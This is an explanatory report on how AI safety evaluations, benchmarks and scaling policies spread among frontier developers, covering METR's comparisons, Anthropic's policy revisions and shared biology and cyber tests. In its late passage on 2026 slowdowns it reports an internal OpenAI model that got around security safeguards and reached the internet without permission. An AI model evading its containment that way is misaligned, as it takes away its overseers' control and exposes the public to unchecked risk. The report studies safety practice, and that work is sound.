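# How safety evaluation methods spread between competing AI developers and across borders

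## What are safety evaluation methods, and how can we tell that one has spread?

Safety evaluations are structured tests of whether an AI model can do something harmful, or tends to. Companies that build the most capable models (called frontier models in the industry) run these tests before a release to learn, for example, whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Independent organisations and government institutes also run them. The practice is only a few years old, but its methods already look similar across companies. Rival firms report scores on the same test questions and publish safety policies with the same parts.

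Some of that similarity comes from copying, but some may exist because firms with the same problem can reach the same answer on their own.

### The tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a safety evaluation of what a model can do in an area such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The cheapest version is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry's association, lists two that developers commonly use for biology. LAB-Bench measures performance on practical biology research tasks. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of questions about knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Benchmarks are quick to run, but a high score is weak evidence that a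 person could do real damage with the answers.

Red-teaming measures a model's danger more directly than a fixed list of tasks does. People or other AI systems deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm, and a biologist playing the attacker can follow up whichever answers look promising. An uplift study, which is a controlled trial with human subjects, is more direct still. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a design in which one group gets the model, another gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much danger the model adds.

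A low score on any of these is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. This effort is usually called elicitation, and it can include prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (extra training). Elicitation can change a result greatly. For example, pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving each task on any one try, and the tries are independent, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%, the expected score is 10% with one attempt per task and about 65% with ten, so two companies could publish these two scores for the same model on the same questions. Their scores could also differ if only one company switched off the model's safeguards first, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score whatever its underlying ability.

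### From a test to a release

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add protections or stop. A safety framework, also called a scaling policy, is the developer's published policy linking evaluations and thresholds to protective measures. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual parts: which catastrophes the developer is worried about, how it will test for the relevant abilities, what safeguards each level of ability requires, and how it will make sure it follows the policy. There is no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own.

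Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 shows how test results can determine a model's safeguards. Anthropic's framework sets out numbered AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. The third level concerns models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To find out whether Opus 4 belonged at that level, Anthropic ran a trial of how far the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It also used expert red-teaming, virology tasks, LAB-Bench and a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave that level of help, so it released the model under level-three safeguards without requiring proof that it was dangerous.

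That account comes from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A developer can also reach a decision more quickly by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts its account of the framework's tests by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. The Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. If the comparison is inconclusive, the Forum's 2025 report suggests checking whether the model removes a specific bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, and then simulating large parts of an attack from end to end.

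### The organisations

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies several separate efforts to write guidance on the subject, in industry, in government and in China.

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are developers whose first safety frameworks date from 2023 and 2024.
- Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had frameworks of their own by April 2025.
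- The Frontier Model Forum is the association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026.
- METR is an American non-profit and outside evaluator, meaning that it tests models it did not build. Alaga and colleagues credit it with a crucial part in popularising safety frameworks.
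- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body, which opened as the AI Safety Institute.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is its American counterpart, also a former AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- The European Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models.
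- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, wrote a risk-management framework for frontier AI together in 2025.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's internet regulator.

### What can travel, and how far in

Four things can pass between these organisations: vocabulary, test sets, testing procedures and policy templates. Vocabulary is the least substantial, since a company can start to write about "red-teaming" or "thresholds" without changing anything it does. Test sets are the easiest to copy exactly, because a file of questions can be shared unchanged. Testing procedures are harder to copy because they include elicitation, the choice of comparison group and a good deal of unwritten craft. Policy templates, which outline safety frameworks, are easy to copy as documents but difficult to put into practice inside a firm.

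Adoption also varies in depth. A developer adopts a method in name by citing it or signing up to it. By Alaga and colleagues' count, thirteen companies did so in May 2024, when they joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised frameworks they had not yet published. A developer adopts a method in procedure by running it, and the evidence is a reported result detailed enough to show what the testers did. It adopts a method in decision when the result changes what it releases or how, as with Opus 4's safeguards. The evidence for this has to come from an account of the decision itself, such as the section on the release process in Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can check adoption in name from a web page, but for adoption in decision they depend mostly on what the company chooses to tell them, which makes it hard to distinguish from merely symbolic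 adoption.

### Borrowing or parallel invention

A citation is the best evidence of borrowing. The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy quotes a definition of red-teaming, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and credits it to the White House executive order on AI of October 2023. The Forum used the government's wording even though it had published its own brief on the meaning of red-teaming in the same month as the order. Copied errors can also show where a text came from. The taxonomy's footnote misnumbers the order as 14410 instead of 14110, so a later document with the same wrong number would almost certainly have copied the Forum and not the White House.

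Shared wording without a citation is weaker evidence that a method has spread. Anthropic called its 2023 framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. Within weeks, the UK government published a paper on AI safety processes whose first item was "Responsible Capability Scaling", under which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to mitigations at each one, and prepare to pause if the mitigations are missing. The phrase and the timing both suggest borrowing. But METR was promoting the same idea in those months, so Anthropic and the UK government could each have taken it from METR independently.

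A named tool is stronger evidence. If a system card gives a score on LAB-Bench, the developer has used LAB-Bench, though the name doesn't show which prompts were used or how many attempts were allowed. A shared author or contractor shows only that a method could have spread. For example, Brian Tse of Concordia AI co-wrote the *Open Problems* paper with researchers from Oxford, MIT and elsewhere. That makes it easy for ideas to move between Chinese and Western risk frameworks in either direction, but it doesn't prove that any particular idea did. Dates are most useful for ruling out influence, because a document cannot be based on one that did not yet exist. Publication dates can still mislead, because a firm may have read a private draft months earlier.

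However, developers may have come up with similar methods without copying each other. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), the standard textbook on how new practices spread, describes an example from diffusion research itself. Sociologists at Keio University in Tokyo developed a concept they called refraction, the degree to which an innovation or its context changes in a new setting. Researchers in the United States independently developed a very similar concept under another name. Companies that build similar models and fear similar disasters are at least as likely to arrive at similar ideas independently.

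Similar documents may also share an older source. The four parts that Alaga and colleagues find in safety frameworks also appear in ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation. An American framework and a Chinese one could both have all four because both drew on the standard. The strongest evidence of spread is therefore a shared arbitrary feature, such as an odd phrase, an unexplained cut-off or a numbering scheme that could easily have been different. Even when two documents are linked, it may be unclear which influenced the other. The Forum's reports describe what its members already do, so a match between a Forum report and an Anthropic system card might mean that Anthropic followed the Forum or that the Forum wrote down Anthropic's practice.

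### Two accounts of why practices spread

Rogers treats diffusion as a kind of communication, in which news of an innovation passes through particular channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation can work well and still spread slowly. A sea captain showed in 1601 that lemon juice kept sailors free of scurvy, but the British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. Innovations spread faster when potential adopters think they improve on current practice, fit existing values and needs, are simple, can be tried on a small scale, and produce results that others can see. Most adopters rely less on scientific studies than on the word of people like themselves who have already tried the innovation.

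For AI developers, this predicts that benchmarks will spread quickly and uplift studies slowly. A team can try a benchmark in an afternoon and see rivals' scores in their system cards. A trial with human subjects requires participants, expert supervision and weeks of work, and outsiders can't see much of what makes it good. The same reasoning predicts that safety staff will trust their counterparts at other firms more than published papers.

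Rogers's other contribution is re-invention, the changes that users make to an innovation as they adopt it. In 1954 Rogers interviewed an Iowa farmer who used a new weed spray in unusual ways, and recorded him simply as an adopter. Later researchers studied such changes and found more re-invention where an innovation was complicated, where adopters had little contact with earlier users, and where its parts could be adopted separately. Safety frameworks fit that description well, since a company can adopt the thresholds without the commitment to pause. Names are a poor guide to whether a practice has changed, because a much-altered practice may keep its old name and adopters may rename an unaltered one out of local pride. One group of researchers measured re-invention by breaking an innovation into elements and counting how many matched the original, a method that would work on safety frameworks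 too.

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, even when this does not make them more efficient. They gave three mechanisms. The first is coercion, which their article, as quoted by the American health-research network CPCRN, defines as formal and informal pressure from the organisations one depends on and from the expectations of the surrounding society. The second is imitation, in which organisations facing uncertainty model themselves on others that seem successful. The third is professional norms, which spread through shared training and networks as people with the same background carry the same idea of good practice into different firms.

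All three have counterparts in AI. If methods spread by coercion, they will follow the demands of laws and large customers, and a developer will adopt what its regulator asks for whether or not its own testers consider it useful. The conditions for imitation are present too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) says that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on, and Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable consensus in February 2026. Without one, a company has reason to copy whichever rival looks most responsible. Professional norms have a direct channel between companies, since the Forum based its brief on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms.

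Neither account implies perfect copies. Later scholars of organisations used the terms "editing" and "translation" to argue that imitation always produces something different from its model. Beckert (2010) calls that argument too defensive because it still starts from the pressures that make organisations alike, and he wants a theory that explains divergence as well as convergence. A simpler rival explanation is that organisations facing the same pressures may grow alike because the same structure suits them all, in which case fashion and prestige need not play a part.

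The two theories differ most clearly on what happens when a method stops working. Rogers expects adopters to drop an innovation when it disappoints them or they find something better, so once every new model passes a benchmark, developers would replace it with a harder one. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically do make or find harder tests at that point. On DiMaggio and Powell's account, a company might keep running the old test because regulators and rivals expect to see the score.

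## How did one company's scaling policy become a common template?

Safety frameworks are easier to trace than tests, because companies publish them in full, with dates and version numbers. In September 2023 Anthropic had the only one. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve include Amazon and Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Their documents differ in length, vocabulary and strictness, but most follow the same six steps.

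### The six steps

A company starts by naming the disasters it fears and describing how a model could contribute to each. METR found that companies most often name biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation. Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells models to businesses, concentrates on more immediate harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

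The company then sets a capability threshold for each risk. Google DeepMind analyses the main ways a model could lead to a disaster, then looks for the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It calls the result a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.

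A model can improve a great deal in training between tests, so the company also needs a testing schedule. In October 2024 Anthropic decided to run a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to an already trained model, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic had once exceeded by three days. Anthropic said the shorter interval pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

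The template next calls for two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft. Deployment measures stop ordinary users from using the dangerous ability through the product. G42 has four numbered levels of each and matches them to its thresholds. A company needs both because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the deployment measures.

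The fifth step is a rule for when to stop. G42's rule is unusually clear. If the company cannot reach the deployment level that a model requires, it restricts deployment, and if it cannot reach the security level, it pauses further development. Restricting deployment does not protect a model from theft, so development has to pause when security falls short.

Last, someone has to be responsible for decisions about risk. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive sign off risk assessments together. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

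The steps depend on one another. A bad test result has no consequence unless the policy sets a threshold, and a company that lacks adequate safeguards can carry on if there is no stopping rule.

### From METR to Seoul

METR dates the idea to its own work in 2023 and treats Anthropic's policy of that September as the first trial. METR has an interest in claiming credit, but Alaga and colleagues also stress its role. Anthropic wanted other developers to follow its lead. In October 2024 it wrote that it had hoped to offer an example for others drafting their own policies, and its policy page (2026) says that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

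OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) on 18 December, three months after Anthropic published its scaling policy. Under the framework, OpenAI graded each risk low, medium, high or critical, and would release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. The three companies used different terms for nearly everything, but they all tested models against thresholds and tied safeguards to those thresholds. By December 2023, OpenAI could have taken that structure from Anthropic, METR or the British government's paper on "Responsible Capability Scaling", so the dates alone don't show where it came from.

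Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, companies jointly adopted this structure in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds. If safeguards could not do so, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company could still choose its own thresholds and tests.

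By METR's count, sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. METR's comparison covers the published policies of twelve of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page listed six other signatories as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

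The total of twelve is probably now too low, because California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. The older documents have kept changing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its policy page still listed version 3.4 as the newest on 2 December. In May, OpenAI put its legal duties into a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as well, because it thought a document written mostly in 2023 no longer fitted its models.

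Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes the spread of such practices partly to recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. He says that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He believes that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei is an interested party, and he names neither the companies nor the practices. His explanation would suit safety frameworks, though, because job candidates can read and compare them, unlike confidential test results.

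METR also helps companies write frameworks. On its *Published company policies* page, it provides two example drafts, one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and invites companies to ask for advice. METR calls the drafts illustrative and says it does not recommend them. But two companies that started from the same draft would produce similar documents, even if neither had read the other's.

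The Frontier Model Forum played a later, more technical part. Its 2025 report on capability assessments came after the first three frameworks and so cannot have shaped them, but a newcomer could use it to fill in the testing step. Microsoft's framework lists the Forum as one of the places where the company will help develop best practice. This confirms that Microsoft works through the Forum, but does not identify any particular method that spread through it.

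### What later adopters kept

METR's comparison makes it possible to count, element by element, how much of the template each of the twelve frameworks kept.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
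| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon lacks only a rule for halting development, and Cohere has four of the nine. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies and found capability thresholds in all of them. As more companies have adopted the template, some have left out parts of it.

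Later adopters tended to leave out the more demanding parts. Every company has sections on accountability and updates, which it can write without testing anything. The rarest elements are full elicitation, which takes skilled staff and computing time, and a promise to halt development, which could lose a company its place in the market. Rogers would expect this pattern when adopters can take the parts of an innovation separately. Another, more innocent explanation is that a company whose models are well behind the frontier has less use for a rule about halting development.

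METR's counts also overstate how similar the frameworks are, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how firmly it bound the company. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Nvidia refers only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR counts both as having conditions for halting development, along with Google DeepMind, whose text mostly gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable.

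The conditions for halting deployment vary as much. Elon Musk's company xAI sets the most exact ones. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Unlike most of these promises, the MASK rule is one an outsider could check, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would still pass.

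### The word "tracked"

Companies whose safety policies share a structure also come to share terms, which can be mistaken for evidence of copying. In April 2025, OpenAI organised the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) around three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI lists dangers it understands less well, such as a model copying itself, separately as Research Categories. In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced the term "tracked capability levels".

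The order of events fits Google DeepMind borrowing the word "tracked" from OpenAI, and both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so their staff had opportunities to pick up each other's vocabulary. But the wording alone shows only a resemblance. OpenAI's tracked categories are areas of risk, whereas Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels are degrees of ability within an area. Google DeepMind already had Critical Capability Levels, so it could have made the new term by replacing "Critical" with "Tracked". "Track" is also a natural verb for what all these companies do with dangerous abilities. It would be much better evidence of borrowing if Google DeepMind also used OpenAI's five criteria or its division between tracked and research categories.

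Microsoft's framework closely resembles OpenAI's 2023 framework. Like OpenAI's, it uses the term "tracked" and grades each capability low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft scores a model before safeguards, then applies enough of them to keep the risk at medium. OpenAI also scored models before and after safeguards, and it set medium as the highest risk allowed for release. Each similarity could be coincidental, but together they suggest that Microsoft drew on OpenAI's framework, especially since it is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

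The policy of Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, also shows signs of borrowing. It lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its risks, meaning that a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold with almost the same name, and METR's researchers were using the phrase in 2023. The phrase is too unusual for Magic to have invented independently, though Magic could have taken it from either. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted its threshold to a "checkpoint", so that reaching it would prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. More than a year later, METR's comparison still showed the risk in Magic's policy.

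### When restraint depends on rivals

Anthropic's first scaling policy had a firm stopping rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced safety procedures. Apart from an exception for extreme emergencies, the rule did not depend on what other developers did.

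Companies have since added clauses to the template that let them respond to rivals' actions, though the triggers differ. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI announced a similar clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

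Google DeepMind may consider its protection of a model's weights adequate if it can "match or exceed" the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks, according to a passage quoted by METR. Those models could include Google DeepMind's own earlier ones, but under this wording the company could also use a rival's practice as the standard.

Meta's policy depends on rivals less obviously, through the wording of its threshold. Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and the company cannot mitigate the risk. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, then on a strict reading Meta's model does not uniquely enable it and falls below the critical threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so new releases do not change the baseline.

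If a rival released a poorly protected model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the companies' policies would allow different responses. OpenAI could relax its safeguards after publicly announcing the change. Google DeepMind could cite the rival's security as a reason to accept its own. Meta could decide that its equally capable model had never reached the critical threshold. Anthropic's current policy is stricter here, because the company promises to maintain its existing protections against non-novel biological weapons whatever others do. Its commitments depend on rivals' actions only for more powerful systems.

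### What Anthropic gave up in version 3

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the old commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next safety level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

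An appendix, which version 3.0 (2026) already contained, sets out when Anthropic does bind itself. In the current version it covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
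- **All relevant competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every company with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could introduce it at a similar cost or effort, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

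Under the first two commitments, Anthropic does not have to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, because it then has no significant lead and its competitors are not all careful. The temptation to cut corners is also strongest in this situation. A revision in April 2026 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, but it did not commit Anthropic to doing so.

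The third commitment is a written promise to copy rivals' safeguards, but only those that are no more expensive for Anthropic than for the company that had them first. It could spread a good safeguard from one company to another without a regulator.

Anthropic ties the phrase "highly capable" to its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers would normally triple both computing power and algorithmic efficiency in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely offsetting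 a slowdown from other causes. This makes the threshold narrower than some readers might have understood from the earlier text, and it also narrows the conditions under which the commitments about competitors apply.

They may apply soon. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

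The loosening is widespread, but the evidence does not establish that it passed from company to company as the template did. The sequence suggests copying, and OpenAI's promise to admit an adjustment publicly resembles Anthropic's rules for justifying a decision by the small size of its own contribution to risk. To do so, Anthropic has to publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. But the companies' policies take rivals into account at different steps and in different words. The companies also faced the same commercial pressure, which could have led each of them to add an escape clause independently.

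### The argument over unilateral promises

In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders saw it as a broken commitment, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. This question bears directly on the template, because companies that followed Anthropic's example in promising to pause could also follow it in withdrawing the promise.

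Anthropic answers that the risk to society depends on all the developers together. It writes in the policy that if one of them paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic admitted in the same passage that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The article also reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns.

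The reply combines two claims, which a calculation with invented numbers helps to separate. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that strict restraint would reduce a developer's chance to 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. It falls to about 20% if one developer holds back and to 3% if all three do. Anthropic is right that joint restraint achieves far more than restraint by one company. But restraint by one company still helps in this example, unless it makes the other two more dangerous. Their individual chances would each have to rise from 10% to more than about 14% for the overall risk to increase.

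The argument for dropping the promise to halt development assumes that a pause would make rivals substantially more reckless or remove a good influence on them. This could be true. Amodei's account of recruitment implies that a leading company can improve the behaviour of others, and that it has less influence when it falls behind. But the account also weakens the argument, since a company that shows restraint may lead others to behave better. The two positions are consistent if rivals will copy a practice that is easy to adopt but not a burdensome one. Most companies copied the accountability section, and fewer copied the promise to halt development.

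Later in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down anyway. OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. He described the decision as proactive, not a response to an incident. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Both companies acknowledged that slowing down hurt them competitively.

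These delays are evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3, that Anthropic would never again let its rivals gain an advantage. They are weaker evidence that the framework works. When a company pauses even though its policy allows it to continue, the decision reflects its leaders' judgement at the time, and outsiders cannot rely on that judgement next year as they could on a binding rule.

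Anthropic can also keep a conditional promise only if it knows how careful its competitors are, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Common requirements would make that easier. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). If every developer had to meet the same standard and let outsiders confirm it, a company would have much less reason to make its own restraint depend on its rivals'.

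## Which benchmarks and test environments do rival developers share?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments let each company choose its own tests, so any borrowing between rivals should show in the benchmarks they share. The fullest public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The institute collected system cards and other evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and listed the tests each one described.

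The table follows nine well-known tests through that evidence. VCT is the Virology Capabilities Test, and the last column covers a set of stealth and situational-awareness challenges. The entries mean:

- **Yes**: the developer reports the test when assessing dangerous abilities or deception.
- **Variant**: it reports a modified or closely related set of questions.
- **Skill**: it reports the score only as a measure of general ability.
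- **?**: the index describes tests in this area without naming them.
- **–**: the index does not mention the test for this developer.

| Developer and model | VCT | LAB-Bench | WMDP | Cybench | CyberGym | RE-Bench | MLE-Bench | MASK | Stealth and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Variant | Variant | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
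| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Skill | – | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | – | – | – | – | Skill | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Large 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

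In July 2026, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) included MLE-Bench among its general results, in a table that also covers rivals' models.

The companies share fewer tests than their similar safety frameworks would suggest. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to a common standard, since four developers report it or a closely related test. Three report Cybench. For five of the nine tests, the index lists only one developer using the test to assess safety. WMDP is one of these, although the Frontier Model Forum listed it in 2025 among the benchmarks that developers commonly use for biology.

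Four companies, three Chinese and one French, report none of the nine as safety tests, though they may still have done some testing. The index records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but it has no details of those evaluations. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* cites a similar finding from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that leading laboratories report capability benchmarks consistently but leave most safety benchmarks blank.

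The table goes out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 evidence sheet, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, listed part of LAB-Bench among Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4, but the 2026 index does not list it for Opus 4.7. The index also used xAI's card for Grok 4.1, although a newer one existed. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the assessment of dual-use capabilities covers weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but still not automated AI research.

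A "yes" also does not show how much a result mattered. For example, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 several machine-learning tasks but did not use the scores to decide whether the model had reached the company's threshold for automated research.

### Biology and cyberattack

SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. A typical question describes a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph, and lists several statements about it. The model gets credit only if it identifies exactly which statements are correct. The test is hard because virologists learn much of the knowledge it covers in the laboratory rather than from books. Experts with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind report results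 on the test. xAI uses only the questions without images, and OpenAI uses a set of 350 unpublished troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio.

LAB-Bench covers more ordinary research work. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, published it in 2024 with more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading a figure, correcting a protocol or planning how to clone a gene. OpenAI uses 108 of the protocol questions, rewritten to require short answers, and compares the model's score with that of 19 people with doctorates. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI tests its models on genetic cloning and understanding scientific papers. Both are LAB-Bench subjects, so xAI probably uses parts of it too.

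If a company publishes results from only one of these two benchmarks, its choice can affect how much progress it appears to have made. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than its predecessors on LAB-Bench but not on the virology test.

WMDP is the simplest of the biology tests and also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, led the development of its 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The makers removed the most hazardous material so that they could publish the questions, and asked about closely related knowledge instead. A high score is therefore indirect evidence that a model also has the dangerous knowledge.

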